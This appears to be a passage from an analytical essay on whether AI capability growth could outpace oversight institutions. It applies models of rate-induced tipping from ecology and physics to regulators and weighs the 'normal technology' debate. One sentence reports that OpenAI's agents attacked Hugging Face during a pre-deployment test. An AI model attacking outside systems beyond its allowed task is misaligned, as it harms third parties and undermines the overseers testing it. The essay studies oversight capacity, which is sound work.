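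*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, illustrates the difference with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars, in development for 20 years, have to learn from painstaking trials on real roads. Mathematical proof is like chess because a computer can check the result, while choosing which safety research to pursue is more like driving.

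The debate often focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, considers it central. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they think improvements to an AI system's design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. But they conceded in 2025 that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

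They have since emphasised this exception more. In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement and the speed of adoption (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also believe adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

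Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the other side's premise as already partly true. The company reports that AI is speeding up its research and that full self-improvement, though not inevitable, could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which supports the first claim, but the leading companies still disagree about how much AI contributes.

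A doubling in speed is an acceleration rather than the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind. But in the lag model, even a smooth doubling of the growth rate is enough to make an institution fail if it could keep up with capability at the old rate but not at the new one.

### How the positions fare against events in 2026

Adoption figures partly support each side. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay cited an August 2024 estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes their use of these figures. Use has grown a great deal since that estimate, but in November *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) still described the adoption of generative AI as ordinary and even boring. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a billion people can use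 AI while most firms have barely reorganised their work around it.

Some limits on the speed of AI adoption have also been easy to remove. Few people used reasoning models when they had to select them by hand, but use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, more broadly, that people can now use a new AI capability as soon as a company releases it, whereas early internet users had years to learn while prices fell and connections improved.

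The events of 2026 count more heavily against the claim that risks arise only at deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used the model. The surge in reported software flaws also did not depend on most people or firms adopting AI, because a fairly small number of people with good tools can submit more reports than NIST can analyse.

Slow adoption therefore gives institutions more or less time depending on what they oversee. Medical device regulators get a lot, because hospitals and manufacturers have to change before the regulators' work does, while evaluators of new models get almost none. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position most convincing for the regulation of ordinary professions and products, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's most convincing for the oversight of AI companies.

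Even for medical devices, the protection depends partly on the regulator. Hospitals adopt AI slowly in part because the FDA requires evidence. If an overloaded FDA began to approve devices by default, hospitals could adopt them faster, which would add to the agency's workload and leave it less time to restore its standards. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription, and here the prediction depends on institutions following the prescription.

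## Estimating the critical rate

Neither side of that debate has estimated how fast AI would have to grow to break an oversight institution. Physicists and ecologists have several ways to find a critical rate, but all of them require knowledge of the system that nobody yet has for regulators or evaluators.

### How other fields find critical rates

The most direct method is to repeat the same change at different speeds, as Tony and colleagues did with the heated duct. Where that is impossible, researchers use a model.

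A few models are simple enough to solve exactly. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, describes a population of size X with a maximum K and a threshold a. Below the threshold, the population has too few members to sustain itself and shrinks:

dX/dt = kX(ln K − ln X)(ln X − ln a)

The forcing raises a. If the population starts at size X₀, it dies out when

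k∫₀^∞ exp(−k∫₀^s ln(K/a) du) ds > 1/ln(K/X₀).

If a stays constant, this condition just means that the population starts below its threshold. If a rises, the outcome depends on the accumulated effect of the rise, and the critical rate is the speed at which the condition's two sides are equal. For example, suppose k and K are both 1, the population starts at 0.5, and a rises from 0.1 to 0.9 at a steady percentage rate. The population dies out if the rise takes less than about 2 units of time and survives if it takes longer.

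In this model only the hilltop moves. The valley floor stays at K, the population's maximum, so a population that starts there survives a rise of any speed. This is therefore preconditioned tipping, as in the duct.

Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, derived an approximation that covers many more systems. They define the sharpness of a ramp, ε, as its top speed divided by its total size. For long, gentle ramps, the critical top speed is the limit for endless drift plus a correction proportional to ε. In the standard example with a smooth ramp, the critical top speed is 1 + 2ε. A shift of 10 with a top speed of 1.25 has an ε of 0.125, so the formula gives 1.25, which is the correct critical speed. The size of the correction depends on how the system behaves close to failure, which nobody has observed for an oversight institution. It also depends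 on how sharply the ramp peaks, and AI growth may not have peaked yet.

Many methods also assume that the forcing eventually settles at a constant level. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* warns that this assumption may not hold for ecosystems, and it may not hold for AI either.

Checking for threshold instability requires less information, but it can show only that some speed is too fast, not which speed. For a regulator, the check would mean judging whether it would eventually recover, with today's staff and rules, if the AI of 2030 arrived overnight.

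For complicated systems, researchers fit a model to data and run it with conditions changing at many speeds. Zhang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Probabilistic anticipation of AMOC transitions under critical forcing magnitudes and rates* (2026) for the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, which fresh water can shut down. Without random fluctuations, the currents in their model survive a very slow increase in fresh water up to 0.53 million cubic metres per second, but collapse at only 0.41 million if the increase takes 200 years.

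The team then added realistic fluctuations and ran each combination of size and speed 20,000 times. In many combinations, the currents collapsed in some runs and survived in others under identical forcing. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the safety limit as a zone in which the probability of collapse rises, instead of a fixed threshold. An institution exposed to scandals, elections and budget cuts would probably have such a zone too.

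### What warning signals measure

As a system approaches a critical level, the pull back toward its stable state weakens, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation), and the measurements vary more widely overall. Researchers use both changes as early-warning signals. For a regulator, the equivalent might be a backlog that takes longer to return to normal after each busy month.

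In rate-induced tipping the valley can keep its shape, so there is no general reason to expect these signals. They can still appear, because a system that trails behind its valley floor sits on a different part of the slope. In the standard example, the recovery rate under a steady drift r is 2√(1 − r), which falls from 2 without drift to 1 when r is 0.75. But the signals can also give false alarms, because they would rise in a system that comes close to failure and then recovers.

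Fast change also leaves less time to act on a warning. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) used a heated duct like Tony's, but raised the power through the critical level, at about 600 watts. Autocorrelation rose well before the duct became loud, while variance rose only as the noise began. The warning time from autocorrelation was proportional to the speed of the increase to the power −0.76, so doubling the speed cut the warning time by about 41 per cent, and a tenfold increase in speed cut it by about 83 per cent. A second signal, based on the regularity of the pressure fluctuations, gave a similar exponent, −0.84.

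The duct also supplied far more data than an institution would, because its sensor took 10,000 readings a second. A regulator that publishes its backlog once a year produces only three readings in a three-year response time, which is far too few to estimate autocorrelation.

Warning signals can also look more reliable than they are. Ritchie and Sieber point out that researchers often test them on past collapses, which leaves out records where the same signals rose but no collapse followed. Official inquiries into failed banks and brokers have the same bias.

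When failures spread from one part of a system to another, the size of successive failures can provide a different kind of signal. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* describes a bundle of fibres under a growing load, in which each broken fibre shifts its load to the others. If all the fibres are equally strong, the bundle can snap without warning. If their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually and there may be no single breaking point. If their strengths vary moderately, the bursts of breakage grow larger as collapse approaches. Oversight institutions differ greatly in staff, powers and money, so a network of them might wear down gradually, with no critical rate for the whole network.

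### Deep-learning predictions

Neural networks can find patterns that the usual signals miss. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, trained them on three simulated systems. One was the standard example with a smooth shift of 3, for which the critical rate is 4/3. They set the rate slightly lower, at 1.25, and added random noise, which made about 37 per cent of the runs tip. They then selected 60,000 runs that tipped and 60,000 that did not, and used 97,200 for training, 10,800 for tuning and 12,000 for testing.

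Autocorrelation and variance could not separate the two groups. The network classified 60 per cent of runs correctly 100 time steps before tipping and 95 per cent 10 steps before; guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The researchers think it detected how far each run had strayed from its valley floor. For two of the systems, networks trained on runs at one speed also worked at others. For the third, which oscillates, they worked well only at similar speeds until the researchers added training data from the other systems.

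Huang and colleagues acknowledge a practical flaw in their method. They trained a separate network for each number of steps before tipping, but nobody watching a real system knows how many steps remain. Zhang and colleagues studied ocean currents with a network that doesn't need this number. It beat the conventional signals 150 and 200 years before a collapse. But when they trained it at only one speed, it did worse in some scenarios with fast change, probably because there was less history to learn from before the collapse.

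High accuracy in a balanced test can also mislead. Suppose 5 per cent of institutions are about to tip, and a network classifies 95 per cent of both groups correctly. Half of its alarms would be false, because safe institutions outnumber the others 19 to 1.

The larger obstacle for AI oversight is the training data. Researchers could simulate 100,000 regulators with the lag model, but the network would learn the model's assumptions, including that regulators have a tipping point.

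### When modest slowing makes little difference

Slowing a change may barely reduce the risk. Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, simulated ten real networks of plants and their pollinators. They raised the pollinators' death rate κ from a lower to a higher value at speed r. For each network they tried 100,000 starting states, all of which would have survived if κ had not changed. The share that collapsed followed the formula

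Φ(r) = B exp(−C(κ_max − κ_min)/r).

As κ rises, the threshold moves towards higher populations. A network that starts just above the threshold moves away from it exponentially, and survives if it gets far enough before the rise ends. A slower rise gives the network more time, so only networks that start very close to the threshold fail.

By Panahi and colleagues' formula, halving the speed of change makes little difference to the probability of collapse when the change is very fast, but a large difference when it is already fairly slow. In their American network, where B is 0.55, C is 0.19 and κ rises by 0.17, slowing the rise from a speed of 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability only from 53 to 52 per cent. Slowing it from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the probability from 11 to 2 per cent, and at a speed of 0.005 the probability is below 0.1 per cent. The formula therefore supports a less drastic conclusion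 than the one they draw, which is that collapse can be avoided only if the speed falls practically to zero.

The starting states also raise the risk. The researchers drew them from the whole range of possible populations, because disturbances often keep ecosystems away from equilibrium, so many of the simulated networks started close to collapse. A network that starts at its stable equilibrium can keep up with a slow enough change. For oversight, the formula would apply best to institutions already in poor condition. Nobody knows whether AI growth is in the range where halving its rate would help.

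### A calculation for AI oversight

The lag model gives a rough critical rate for AI oversight. On a logarithmic scale, the long-run lag is the growth rate times the institution's response time, so the critical rate is the tolerance divided by the response time.

At three capability doublings a year, as in the earlier example, an institution with a three-year response time trails by nine doublings, a 512-fold gap. One with a three-month response time trails by 0.75 doublings. If both institutions can tolerate a lag of four doublings, the slower one can keep up with at most about 1.3 doublings a year and the faster one with 16.

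The growth rate is the best-measured input. METR's doubling time of 129 days corresponds to 2.8 doublings a year, with an uncertainty range of 2.3 to 3.5. Other measures range from 1.3 doublings a year for new computing capacity to 3.9 for training computation adjusted for better algorithms, a threefold difference.

Response times vary much more. The slowest in this table is 11 times the fastest:

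| Response | Time taken | Lag at 2.8 doublings a year | Lag at 1.3 to 3.9 doublings a year | Critical rate if tolerance is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's first order against ChatGPT | 4 months | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 12 a year |
| METR's enlarged set of tasks | 10 months | 2.4 | 1.1 to 3.3 | 4.8 a year |
| The slowest of three US federal measures | 664 days | 5.1 | 2.4 to 7.1 | 2.2 a year |
| EU fines for general-purpose models | 44 months | 10.4 | 4.8 to 14.3 | 1.1 a year |

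These times come from single cases and are only proxies for the model's response time, but they are enough to compare the inputs. With a tolerance of four doublings, the two fastest institutions cope at every growth rate in the table, while the slowest doesn't cope at any of them. The choice of growth rate changes the result only for the US federal measure.

Slower growth would also change only the US result. If the doubling time returned to the historical 210 days, the lag for the US measure would fall from 5.1 doublings to 3.2, which is within the tolerance. The EU's lag would fall from 10.4 to 6.4, which is still too large.

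The tolerance of four doublings is invented, however, because nobody has measured the tolerance of any oversight institution. Only the fastest institution in the table copes with present growth if the tolerance is one doubling, but all four cope if it is 11. Response time is therefore the most important input that researchers can measure, but whether there is a problem depends on the unknown tolerance.

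If the slowest institution in the table started with no lag, it would fall four doublings behind after about 1.8 years of growth at the present rate.

### Why one history cannot reveal the critical rate

If an AI regulator failed, researchers would have difficulty working out whether AI capability had grown too fast or reached too high a level, because speed and level have risen together. Suppose that capability grows exponentially at a continuous rate of 2 per year, doubling about every four months. Its speed in points per year is then always twice its level in points. If a regulator failed when growth reached 1,000 points a year, it also failed when capability reached 500 points, and researchers could not tell from its records which of these mattered.

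Measuring capability on a logarithmic scale does not help much, because steady exponential growth then has a constant speed and there are no slower and faster periods to compare. AI growth has accelerated, but the faster period came later, when AI was also more capable, so it is hard to separate the effect of speed from that of capability.

The institution changes as well. The crisis of the late 1960s made Wall Street's overseers react faster, so a critical rate estimated from 1968 data would have been out of date by 1971. An AI regulator might hire specialists, adopt AI tools or lose its budget within a single doubling of AI capability.

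Failure is also hard to date. Pavithran and Sujith had this problem even with continuous measurements of a single duct, because the oscillations took time to grow while the power kept rising. They dated the change to the moment when the oscillations grew fastest. At one of their faster settings, the power was by then about 470 watts above the critical level. Someone could date a regulator's failure from the first inspections it skipped, the departure of its best staff or a public scandal several years later, and each date would give a different speed and level.

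Chance makes a single case even less informative. Suppose one theory implies that an institution has a 30 per cent risk of failure at the present speed, and another implies 5 per cent. The institution's survival would support the second theory only slightly, because survival was likely under both (70 and 95 per cent).

Yoshioka's study shows how easily a tipping model can fit a single history. Japan's inland fishing cooperatives had 215,384 members in 1963, 567,113 in 1983 and 213,182 in 2023. Yoshioka fitted seven parameters to 12 such counts, and the model came within 8 per cent of each one. He considers the history consistent with rate-induced tipping.

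But the fitted values are extreme. The threshold starts at practically zero members and ends one member below the largest possible membership. The midpoint of its rise is 1929, 34 years before the data begin. With the threshold ending so close to the maximum, almost any membership would eventually die out even if the threshold rose slowly, so the fit is weak evidence that speed was the cause. The model predicts that the last members will leave in 2051, whereas an earlier statistical analysis predicted 2035 or 2036. Yoshioka acknowledges that finding the cause would require models of the environmental and social changes behind the decline.

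### The case against social tipping points

Some researchers doubt that "tipping point" is a useful description of social change. Manjana Milkoreit warned in 2023 that scholars were applying the term to societies too often. *Social tipping points and adaptation limits* describes the evidence in climate adaptation research as limited and most of the discussion as conceptual or anecdotal. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues object that the term oversimplifies the varied ways natural and human systems change (*'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, 2025). They also argue that such uncertain and abstract thresholds are ineffective for prompting action or setting governance goals, and they call for more specific language.

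Defenders of the concept reply that it needs a stricter definition. They reserve the term for changes that have a threshold, reinforce themselves once past it, and persist. The same definition can cover a lake and a society even though the causes differ.

AI oversight does not yet meet this definition, so rate-induced tipping is still only a hypothesis about it. A failure could plausibly reinforce itself, for example if backlogs drove away reviewers, but nobody has found a threshold, and growth has not slowed for long enough to test whether a failure would persist.

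The practical objection is harder to answer, because a government cannot keep AI growth below a critical rate that nobody can estimate. But it can still act on quantities it can measure. For example, it could limit how long serious reports may wait, which would be useful whether or not a longer wait would lead to collapse. This would also protect against gradual decline, which can do as much harm as tipping and which a search for thresholds could miss.

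### Data that would narrow the estimate

Institutions could collect most of the missing data without waiting for a disaster:

| Unknown | Useful data |
|---|---|
| Tolerance | How many deliberately planted faults reviewers catch as their lag grows |
| Response time | Dates of several successive revisions by the same institution |
| Self-reinforcing failure | Monthly figures on backlogs, resignations and time spent on each case |
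| Persistence | The same figures for several years after growth slows |
| Speed or level | Results from similar institutions that reached the same level of AI use at different speeds |
| The role of chance | Outcomes for every institution in a group, including those that coped |

Planted faults would be the most valuable, because they measure whether an institution still does its job. An agency could slip 100 applications with known defects into its normal workload each year. If reviewers usually catch 90 of them, chance alone would typically change that number by about three, so a fall to 75 would be a clear warning even if the agency had no backlog. The test would have to include new kinds of defects as AI changes, or reviewers could keep scoring well on problems that no longer matter.

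Researchers could use the uneven spread of AI between countries to separate the effect of speed from the effect of level. Data protection authorities will reach the same level of use in different years and at different speeds. Authorities that reach that level later can copy what worked elsewhere, which would make the comparison imperfect. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing authorities that reached the level in the same year, some after a slow rise and others after a fast one.
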